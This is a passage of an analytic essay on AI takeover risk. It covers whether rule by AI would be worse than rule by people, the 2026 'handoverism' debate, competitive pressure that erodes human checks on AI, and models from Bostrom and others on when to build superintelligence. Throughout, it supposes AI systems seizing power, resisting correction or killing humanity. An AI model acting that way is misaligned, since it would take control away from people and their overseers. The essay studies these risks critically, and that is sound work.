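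Even without a sudden breakdown, a society could become unable to reverse its decisions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. Together, the workers would be much more powerful than humans, and people who later regretted delegating to them would eventually be unable to undo it.

What people do beforehand partly determines how reversible a failure is. If the country with the million AI pension officials keeps paper records and 50,000 trained people in reserve, a total failure means late pensions. If it closes the training schools and throws away the records, the same failure could leave millions of old people without food. The reserve costs money every year, and it looks like a waste after a long run of good results.

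### The comparison with corporations

Grace objects that the whole case for catastrophe proves too much. Most of the argument still seems to work if one replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, such as higher revenue, that are not quite the same as everyone else's. A large corporation can do things that no individual can, and more money and power would help it do more. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken over the world or ruined it, yet most people are broadly glad to have them.

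Corporations show that a powerful agent with imperfect aims doesn't have to be catastrophic. Grace suggests that they haven't been because they consist of people, who can rein them in, and because they may not be intelligent or coherent enough to do worse. If so, anyone who argues that AI would be catastrophic has to explain why the same things wouldn't protect us from AI.

Corporations face limits that advanced AI may not. A corporation needs employees to poison a river, and any of them might refuse or call a newspaper. It can't copy its best engineer a million times, and its departments often work against one another. Today's AI systems also depend on people, which supports Grace's view for now, but companies are working hard to reduce that dependence.

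Corporations also operate under governments more powerful than themselves. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies to Grace that governments are the better comparison, because we should expect the greatest risks from the most powerful organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have caused disasters for their own people. The reply adds that some corporations might also keep nuclear weapons if governments allowed it.

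The history of the East India Company suggests that this is right. Britain let the company raise an army, which by the early nineteenth century was about twice the size of Britain's own, and the company conquered much of India. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858, after a rebellion that began among its soldiers. If a company were staffed by copies of one obedient model, no one could count on a rebellion like that to stop it.

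## Whether rule by AI would be worse than rule by people

A takeover could be led by a dictator with a million obedient AI agents, who would not need loyal soldiers or tax collectors. It might also be carried out by an AI system with a million copies of itself and no human dictator. According to the status quo argument, rule by AI need not be any worse than rule by people, since people have already produced Stalin and Pol Pot. Others go further and say that we should give AI power willingly because it would govern better than we do.

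### Comparing those who would seize power

In a Forethought note, Davidson treats both takeover by an AI system and takeover by a few people using AI as serious risks, and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. He expects AI to behave better than a randomly chosen person, but a randomly chosen person doesn't try to take over the world. He therefore compares the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would, and this comparison can favour the people instead.

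He illustrates the point with two curves, one for people and one for AI. The curve for people is narrow because most of us value much the same things, such as love, games and friendship. The curve for AI has a better average but is much wider, because we know so little about what future systems will value.

Davidson's curves have no numbers on them, but some invented ones show how the reversal works. Suppose people's values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Higher scores are better, and anyone who scores below −2 will seize power given the chance. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, those below the cut-off have an average of

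*μ* − *σ* × *φ*(*z*)/*Φ*(*z*)

Here *z* is (−2 − *μ*)/*σ*, *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ*(*z*) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of *z*.

- For people, *z* is −2. About 2.3% of them would seize power, and their average score is 0 − 1 × 0.054/0.0228, or −2.4.
- For AI systems, *z* is −1. About 15.9% would seize power, and their average score is 1 − 3 × 0.242/0.159, or −3.6.

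So although AI is better than people on average, the AI systems that seize power are worse than the people who do, and about seven times as common.

The result depends on AI systems varying more than people do. If they varied equally, the AI systems that seized power would average −2.3, slightly better than the people who did. With these averages and this cut-off, the AI systems that seize power are worse on average than the people once the standard deviation among all AI systems exceeds about 1.2.

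The spread in the human curve reflects real differences between people, while the spread in the AI curve mostly reflects our own uncertainty. If the leading agents are copies of one model, they share its values. The 15.9% would then be the chance that all of them would seize power, not the share of them that would.

Davidson adds that the human curve may have a long bad tail too. The people most willing to seize power are likely to be self-obsessed, manipulative and remorseless, traits that psychologists call the dark triad. If we give people the same standard deviation as AI systems, 3, those who seize power average −3.8, slightly worse than the AI systems. Nobody has measured either tail, so we can't use the calculation to decide which kind of takeover to fear more.

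### Good aims without restraint

Davidson then argues that whether an agent seizes power depends more on its restraint, meaning its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, than on its long-term aims, so a cut-off based on good values is not quite right. An agent that judges actions only by their results has a reason to seize power, no matter which results it wants. Somebody who would break any law to end malaria is more likely to attempt a coup than a selfish person who obeys the law out of habit.

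For AI, restraint includes corrigibility, or accepting correction from people. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, but Davidson thinks it would be only moderate evidence that the system's other values were bad.

We can add this to the calculation. Suppose that the agents who seize power are the least restrained 2.3% of people and the least restrained 15.9% of AI systems. How bad their values are now depends on the correlation between restraint and good values:

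| Correlation | People who seize power | AI systems that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

If the correlation between restraint and good values is 1, the least restrained agents have the worst values, which gives the original result. If it is 0, whether an agent seizes power is unrelated to its values, so AI still has better values on average. AI and humans come out equal at a correlation of about 0.45.

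The correction therefore favors AI, but we can only guess by how much. The correlation between restraint and good aims may also differ between AIs and people. Developers use much the same training to give a model both, so a failure at one suggests a failure at the other, as Davidson acknowledges. Among people, the correlation may be weaker, since many revolutionaries have sincerely believed in their cause.

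### What they would do with power

Davidson thinks AI is less likely than humans to be sadistic or vengeful. These traits matter more in an absolute ruler than in a pharmacist or a driver. An AI system with strange goals might destroy us because we were in the way, but it would not want to keep its enemies alive to hurt them.

He also offers a reason to expect better of human rulers: much of dictators' cruelty is a means of keeping power, so one with no rivals left and plenty of everything might become kinder. Stalin's example is discouraging because his worst purges came in 1937 and 1938, years after he had defeated his main rivals. He may still have believed he was surrounded by plotters, though.

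Competence also favours AI, and Davidson considers this "a very big deal." A world ruler could make a mistake that nobody else could correct, such as issuing a threat and then having to carry it out. An AI system clever enough to seize the world would probably avoid the stupidest errors. But as Davidson says, a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too. Competence is also good only if the ruler's aims are tolerable, because a competent tyrant would leave fewer people alive to resist.

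The aims themselves may be odd. If developers train future systems mostly on tasks that a computer scores, Davidson expects the systems to care about things like making progress minute by minute, writing well-organised code and avoiding anything not strictly necessary for the task. He says such systems might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects them to create a lot that people would value. That seems optimistic, because principles that suit a software project might lead a ruler to neglect things like music as unnecessary.

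Davidson doesn't believe AI will have truly alien aims, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and machines learn. One critic replied that training often produces goals the trainers never intended. For example, a program meant to recognise skin cancer learned to look for rulers, because doctors had often photographed suspicious growths with a ruler beside them. People understand what a ruler is, so the example doesn't refute Davidson. The critic expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, but admitted this was an intuition.

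The same critic makes a better argument about extinction. Almost no competent person wants everybody dead. Once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people, whether it is their love, admiration or fear. Even a tyrant therefore wants subjects, while an AI system might have no use for humans.

Someone else replied that no one has ever been powerful enough to do without other people. Past conquerors spared millions because they needed workers and soldiers. A dictator with AI agents would not need them, and might even come to prefer the company of machines. This is possible, but a human dictator seems far more likely than an AI system with unknown aims to want some living subjects. As long as people survive, their descendants have some chance of a better government. Stalin's death in 1953 ended the worst of the terror, although a future dictator might use AI to live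 much longer or to choose a like-minded successor.

This seems to me a strong reason for anyone who gives a lot of weight to humanity's long-term survival to fear AI takeover more. Someone who worries most about deliberate cruelty could reasonably reach Davidson's conclusion. Neither conclusion supports the status quo argument, because a disaster doesn't become acceptable when another would be worse.

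But it could affect what developers should do. An AI system that obeys every order is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a person who wants to seize it. In the die-roll experiments, the models' obedience made them more useful to cheaters than human helpers were. A system that refuses to help with a coup offers some protection against human takeover, but only if developers can build in that refusal without also training it to overrule people whenever its judgment differs from theirs.

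### When an AI would be a good successor

Christiano asked a related question in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He was mainly interested in what AI systems would do with the rest of the universe over the very long run, not in what would happen to us on Earth. A future run by AI could be good because the AI wants what we want, or because it flourishes in its own way and we would be glad that it does, as we might be glad about a kind civilisation on another planet.

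He called an AI system a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This is a demanding standard. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the future under a good successor has to be worth more than 90.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%. His guess still conflicts with two common views. People who assume that any unaligned AI would make the future worthless put the figure at about 0%, while people like Dietrich, who think humans should make way for machines, are right only if it is close to 100%.

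The essay also distinguishes being a moral patient from having goals that would be good to fulfill. A being is a moral patient if its own welfare matters, so that hurting it is wrong. Human dictators are moral patients, but that doesn't make it good for them to get what they want. Proof that an AI system was conscious would therefore give us a reason to treat it well, but not to let it rule.

Christiano took seriously a version of the golden rule that says we should be generous to a mind that would have been generous to us if our positions were reversed. But he worried that people would sympathize with AI systems for poor reasons, such as their appealing manner. This worry is reasonable, since raters already prefer chatbots' moral advice partly for its style. A company could make its AI product charming long before anyone knew whether it would have been generous to us.

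### The handover dispute of November 2026

AI could come to rule without seizing power if people handed it over. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) uses "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and heard the view often. One person building AI at a large lab said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying.

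In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports AI handover. Williams also describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. Both claims are impressions rather than survey results.

Versions of rule by AI vary a lot. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five, with names such as "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". "God" comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that if we built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, we might as well ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

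Supporters of handover do not necessarily want it soon. Teslo says the most concrete account of handover is in *AI 2040*, a proposal from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

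Rivals had already begun to attack the idea. Wang's warning against a handover appeared on 22 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said curing cancer in return for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch.

Amodei replied on the day of Mills's report. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if one central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but thinks it "clearly desirable in many cases" to let AI do a whole task. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about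 human control while building much the same products.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams does not believe the denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

Some of the evidence against Amodei is weaker than it looks. The Straits Times quotes his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders, and they'll be ordering humans" around. In Mills's fuller account, Amodei was talking about research labs, where AI might replace the professor who supervises graduate students, not about government.

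His distinction is harder to apply to another passage, from a 2024 essay, in which he described one possible economy where AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. He said that the systems' judgements could derive from human values. Still, deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, so an AI system that allocated everyone's income would be doing much of the work of government even if someone described it as a task.

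The executives also have commercial reasons for what they say. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and OpenAI and Meta compete with it. All three companies are developing AI that does more on its own, so the executives' stated views on handover are a poor guide to how much power their products will have.

### How far government resembles driving

Self-driving cars are the best argument for handing power to AI, because they are one case where handing over control has worked. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The case for letting them drive depends on an agreed measure of success, a very large number of trials and the possibility of returning to human drivers.

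Almost everyone agrees that a car should not hit people, but governments have to choose between goals that people rank differently. Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow a factory that would add $500 million a year to residents' incomes but whose smoke would kill 40 people a year. If the city will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death, the deaths count as a loss of $400 million, which is less than the added income, so it allows the factory. If it will pay up to $15 million, the loss is $600 million and it rejects the factory. An AI system could forecast both effects perfectly and still be unable to determine which choice was better until somebody gave it a value for a life.

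The system could ask residents and use their average answer. But averaging is a political choice too, since people who live downwind of the factory may think their answers should count for more.

Some government work has an agreed measure of success, such as how quickly ambulances arrive or how reliably a tax office finds arithmetic mistakes. The comparison with driving works fairly well for these jobs, and Amodei's distinction would let AI do them. The comparison doesn't work for deciding how many ambulances to buy and whom to tax for them.

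There would also be far fewer trials of AI government than of self-driving cars. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, while the world has only about 200 countries. Suppose that a stable democracy has a 1 in 300 chance each year of collapsing into dictatorship. By the 3/*n* rule, AI governments would need a combined 900 years without a collapse, such as 30 countries for 30 years each, to show that they were no more likely to fail. If all 30 used the same model, their results would not be independent. Bad government can also take much longer to detect than a car crash, since a bad pension policy may take decades to do its damage.

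A country could gather some evidence safely by letting an AI system make recommendations that nobody had to follow. Its forecasts would be easy to check, but its policies would be much harder to judge because no one can see what the rejected ones would have done.

Giving up robotaxis is easy enough, at least for now. When Cruise stopped its driverless service, its passengers could still drive or take a bus. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe theories on which people who have given up enough decisions may lose the skills, institutions and political standing they need to take those decisions back. They say no widely accepted measure tracks how close we are to that point.

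Elections are the usual way to remove a bad government, and voters don't have to prove that it is bad. An AI system that governed for four years and then faced a vote would preserve this, provided that it couldn't rig the election and that enough people still knew how to govern. There is no obvious equivalent for removing Alexander's "God", so we would need to be much more confident before switching it on than we need to be before letting a car on the road.

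### The right to decide

Passing all these tests would not by itself give an AI system the right to rule. A neighbour who is better with money than you has no right to take over your bank account, even if you would end up richer. The philosopher David Estlund makes this objection to government by experts, arguing that someone can be right about what should be done without being entitled to give orders.

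There is a serious case for rule by AI based on Joseph Raz's account of authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have good reason to do by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. Pilots follow air traffic controllers on this basis. If an AI government prevented wars and epidemics that we would have failed to prevent, it would seem to have legitimate authority by Raz's test because it decides better than we do.

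But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Whom to marry is a common example. Most people would refuse to let a matchmaking program choose for them, even if it might choose better. The crux is whether making a society's laws is also such a matter, or is more like landing a plane, where deciding correctly is more important.

Benjamin Boudreaux, in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), defends self-determination on the ground that we need agency to choose and pursue anything else we value. On this view, a people that gives up control of its future also loses the ability to change its mind about everything else it values. A parent whose child died of a disease that an AI government would have prevented might not find this convincing. The people harmed by a decision to keep self-determination are often not the ones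 who made it.

People would lose much less by staying in charge if they took good advice from AI. Suppose an elected government accepts 90 of an AI system's 100 recommendations. Handing over power would change only the other ten decisions. It would help where the government was wrong to refuse and do harm where it was right, and it would also remove the government's power to refuse later. The case for handover therefore has to be based on the good advice that people would reject, not on everything that AI could do for us.

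People have also argued for rule by better-informed humans. In *The New Libertarian Elitists*, Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2023) describe right-wing intellectuals who say that citizens are too biased and ignorant for democracy and that the knowledgeable should have more power. They note that these intellectuals count people as knowledgeable if they believe in neoclassical economics and efficient markets. Handing power to AI raises a similar problem, because somebody must decide that the AI is aligned "to our own satisfaction", and a few hundred engineers in San Francisco might be satisfied well before anyone in Lagos or Jakarta was.

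A defender of AI rule can reply that most human governments would fail a test of consent too. According to *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, just over a quarter of humanity now lives in democracies, down from almost half in 2016. Much of the drop comes from India, which the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, no longer classes as a democracy. For somebody living under a dictator, an AI government might be at least as legitimate and much more competent. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all human rule is legitimate, but it gives nobody a reason to replace an elected government, and people under a dictator could want a democracy instead.

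A vote could probably make it legitimate for an AI system to govern for a fixed term, just as it does for a human president. It is more doubtful that a vote could legitimize handing over power permanently, because that would also take the decision away from people not yet born.

No public has voted on anything like this. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate process would begin with the question of whether to build such AI at all. Anthropic and a nonprofit gathered about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles Anthropic gives Claude, but Lovely objects that the company could decide what to do with their suggestions. When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he feared that a single government could abuse it. He suggested joint oversight by several elected governments,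 which he thought would take years.

Lovely's standard would be very demanding for most inventions, since nobody voted on the car or the internet. But the public has a much stronger claim to be asked first when developers say their product could cause human extinction, which the inventors of the car did not say.

### Handover without a decision

Power could also pass to AI without anyone voting for it or seizing it. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls the expectation that this will happen the "silent consensus" of the AI industry. In an October lecture at Harvard, which became the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he said that people in the industry agree about this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the consensus. As The Harvard Crimson reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), he argues that its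 supporters would have predicted far more unemployment by now if they had known five or ten years ago what today's AI could do.

That is good evidence that change has been slower than some people expected, but it doesn't show where the change will stop. Ball accepts that he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI start to beat companies run by people, he said, liberalism may have to abandon many of its basic principles.

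Competition could lead to rule by AI even if every manager disliked it. Suppose ten shipping companies each have a human director who checks the AI system's decisions, which takes a day. One company drops the check, answers customers within a minute and wins business from the others. The others then have to drop the check too or lose more customers. After a few years, AI runs the shipping industry, and no company could easily take back control on its own.

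The same thing could happen to governments that fear falling behind a rival. Amodei, who wants democratic control of AI, told CBS in February that defending democracy might eventually require fully autonomous weapons if its adversaries used them first.

Mowshowitz argues that critics of handover mostly have no workable alternative. He thinks every other plan is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes using aligned AI systems to monitor others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good proposal of its kind, but it requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know of a good way to set one.

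If Mowshowitz is right, saying that people should stay in charge achieves little unless somebody also slows the process down. Outsiders can hardly tell how far it has gone. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, wants governments to make AI companies report how much of their own work they have automated. Anthropic did report, in the filing for its stock market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

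## Whether the world without advanced AI is a safe baseline

Any limit on how fast AI improves also delays whatever good it could do. This matters most to people who compare AI with humans and conclude that delay is itself dangerous. They can fairly say that a world run by humans is not safe either. While we wait for better AI, people will keep dying of disease and old age, and governments will keep their nuclear weapons ready to launch.

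### The dangers we already have

Experts have badly misjudged dangerous technology before. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a disputed number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster worse than any in history, so the published estimates are judgements. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. These are Ord's figures and the two groups' median answers:

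| Cause | Ord | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The figures for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 300, partly because Ord also counts disasters that ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. The estimated risk from nuclear war is much higher if we count disasters that most people survive. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear war killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the experts put it at 8%.

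The estimates used to show that the present is dangerous also rank AI above nuclear war and engineered pandemics in all three columns. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy in nature that threatens the species using it, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without endangering themselves. This too is a poor reason to rush to build AI, which would add more of the trait that, on this argument, makes humans dangerous.

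The number of ordinary deaths is much better known. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts it at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Most people die of diseases that become more common with age, such as heart disease and cancer. An AI system that cured these diseases would save more people each year than most wars have killed.

### The reversal test

Some opposition to AI may come from a preference for what we are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one of its examples, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability in a survey. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred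 to keep their service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse has to say whether lowering it would also make things worse. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most points on a curve aren't peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were at one. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to safe medical treatments that would make people more intelligent. Many people object to these treatments, but hardly any of them want to make everyone slightly less intelligent.

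People can pass the test. For example, Americans might agree that the metric system is better but still think switching would cost too much. Turning down a small expected gain can also be sensible if it carries a risk of a large loss.

Many opponents of more capable AI pass the test easily because they want to move in the other direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, and acknowledges that this would give up some benefits and create some routes to authoritarian rule. The test is harder for someone who wants to freeze AI at exactly today's level, though they might answer that today's models are useful and still too weak to take over. It is also hard for someone who thinks AI is advancing at the right speed, since competition between companies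 largely set that speed and nobody chose it for safety.

The status quo argument treats the present rate of human wrongdoing as the level below which we needn't worry about AI. If people committed twice as many murders, then by the same argument, it would be acceptable for AI systems to kill twice as often. The argument gives no reason why the limit should be today's rate rather than half of it.

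Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and a safe treatment permanently raises intelligence by enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so people become more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put the poison back to prevent this, which suggests that the treatment would have been worth having without the poison.

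We could tell a similar story about AI. A new disease overwhelms the hospitals, and a powerful AI system takes them over and brings the death rate back to normal. When the disease dies out, few people would switch off the system if that meant more patients would die. But by then the system would have run for years without a disaster. Bostrom and Ord assume their treatment is safe, whereas people disagree about whether advanced AI is safe. They also say in a footnote that the test gives a less definite answer when the change is very large, as it would be with superintelligence.

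Someone who is sure that the world would be better with superintelligence can still have a good reason not to build it yet. A family that lives beside a volcano faces a state risk, which adds up for as long as they stay. If they sail away across a stormy sea, they face a transition risk, which they take once. If they stay tonight, they can probably still sail tomorrow, perhaps in better weather, but if they drown, they can't go back. This is the best defence of keeping the present state for now, but it only works if waiting is likely to make the transition safer and the risks of the present state are fairly low.

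### A sum over 100 years

Suppose everything except AI has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. This is close to Ord's estimates for non-AI risks, which come to about 9% over a century. Suppose also that building advanced AI carries a one-time 10% risk of catastrophe, but that if it goes well, the AI reduces the other risks to 0.01% a year. The 10% is also Ord's figure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates range from 5% to 10%.

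The chance of catastrophe over the next 100 years is then:

- **Never build AI:** 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> = 9.5%
- **Build it now:** 1 − 0.9 × 0.9999<sup>100</sup> = 10.9%
- **Wait ten years and halve the AI risk:** 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup> × 0.95 × 0.9999<sup>90</sup> = 6.8%

Waiting is the best of the three options. It adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk from other causes but removes 5 points of AI risk. Waiting ten years would still be better than building now if it cut the AI risk from 10% to anything below about 9.2%.

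The result depends heavily on how much safer AI becomes while we wait. If ten years of work reduce the risk from AI only to 9.5%, the total risk is 11.2%, which is worse than building now. If the risk from AI keeps halving every ten years, the best time to build is about 30 years from now, and the total risk falls to 4.8%.

The answer also depends on how dangerous the world is without AI. The superforecasters' estimates imply a yearly risk of only about 0.01% from other causes. If AI would reduce that to 0.001%, never building it gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and building it now gives 10.1%. If the yearly risk from other causes is 0.5%, never building AI gives 39%. Building it now gives 10.9%, and waiting ten years to halve the AI risk is hardly any better, at 10.5%.

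The calculation assumes that AI would make us much safer from other risks. If AI left those risks at 0.1% a year, building it now would carry a total risk of 18.6%, almost twice the risk of never building it. The same would be true if AI reduced the other risks but added a similar yearly risk of its own, such as a correlated failure after decades of good conduct.

The case for eventually building AI is stronger when we look further ahead. Over 1,000 years, the chance of catastrophe is 63% if we never build it and 19% if we build it now. But the 9.2% threshold for waiting ten years stays the same however far ahead we look, because waiting changes only what happens in the first ten years and the size of the AI risk.

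The waiting period may also be more dangerous than the present. Gan points out that companies would keep running their existing models during a pause, so any danger from those models would continue. If the yearly risk during the ten-year wait were above about 0.55%, building now would be better, even though waiting halves the AI risk.

Gan bases a more detailed case on estimates from the AI Futures Project, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if the leading companies go at full speed and about 40% if regulators cap the risk each company may take. In Gan's model, a developer devotes a year entirely to safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has grown by then, it can use most of that power for further safety research. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI over five years.

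This assumes that safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's reading of the AI Futures Project's figures implies. If it is less than about 57% as productive, no plan could keep the danger under Gan's monthly limit without delaying AI by more than a year. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that a superintelligence would probably end ageing and disease, and that it could protect us from other new technologies, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If the weapons came first, we would have to survive them without a superintelligence's help, and then survive the arrival of superintelligence too. He concluded that developing superintelligence carefully but as soon as possible would probably minimise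 the overall risk.

*Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, estimates how many people might live if humanity spread through space. By that estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the expansion by more than ten million years.

His 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom says that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a friendly superintelligence would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy when

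(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 97%. If the superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. The risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a rate *r* as safety research advances. People's yearly risk of death is *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

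*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or no delay if this is negative. For example, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
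| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense here only when the risk is high and falls at a slow to moderate rate. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

Bostrom adds that if people care 3% less about each further year into the future, a 50% risk that never falls becomes a reason never to launch. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for a few months to a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

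### Objections to Bostrom's model

The model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay because it assumes a constant yearly risk of death of 1/40, while people with an average of 40 years left mostly die towards the end of that period. At the model's rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's own daily figure implies.

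This makes a big difference in the middle of the table. Suppose the AI risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year improves everyone's chance of surviving the launch by 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is also 2 points. At the actual death rate of about 0.75%, the loss is only 0.6 points. The best delay becomes about ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for the ageing of people now alive.

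Critics have mostly objected to what the model counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers people's wellbeing but hardly any of their other preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

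Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, adds that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Another commenter says that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think the interests of existing people are all that matters, and that he examined them separately because they may be one part of a more complex view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers can easily remember the comparison with surgery and forget that the analysis covers only existing people's interests. The comparison also leaves out consent, since a surgical patient has agreed to the risk, while a failed launch would also kill people who had refused it.

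In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for giving priority to people now alive, because nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. He also argues that if AI systems killed us, they might build a civilisation of their own, so the future would not be empty. This is reassuring only if the AIs would be good successors. Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one point.

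His examples are consistent with a simple count of lives. Even if AI would have prevented every death, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. So if we count only existing people, and count them equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In the sum over 100 years, which counted only catastrophes, the threshold was about 0.08 points. Including ordinary deaths therefore makes the threshold roughly nine times as high, but a delay that makes AI much safer is still worthwhile.

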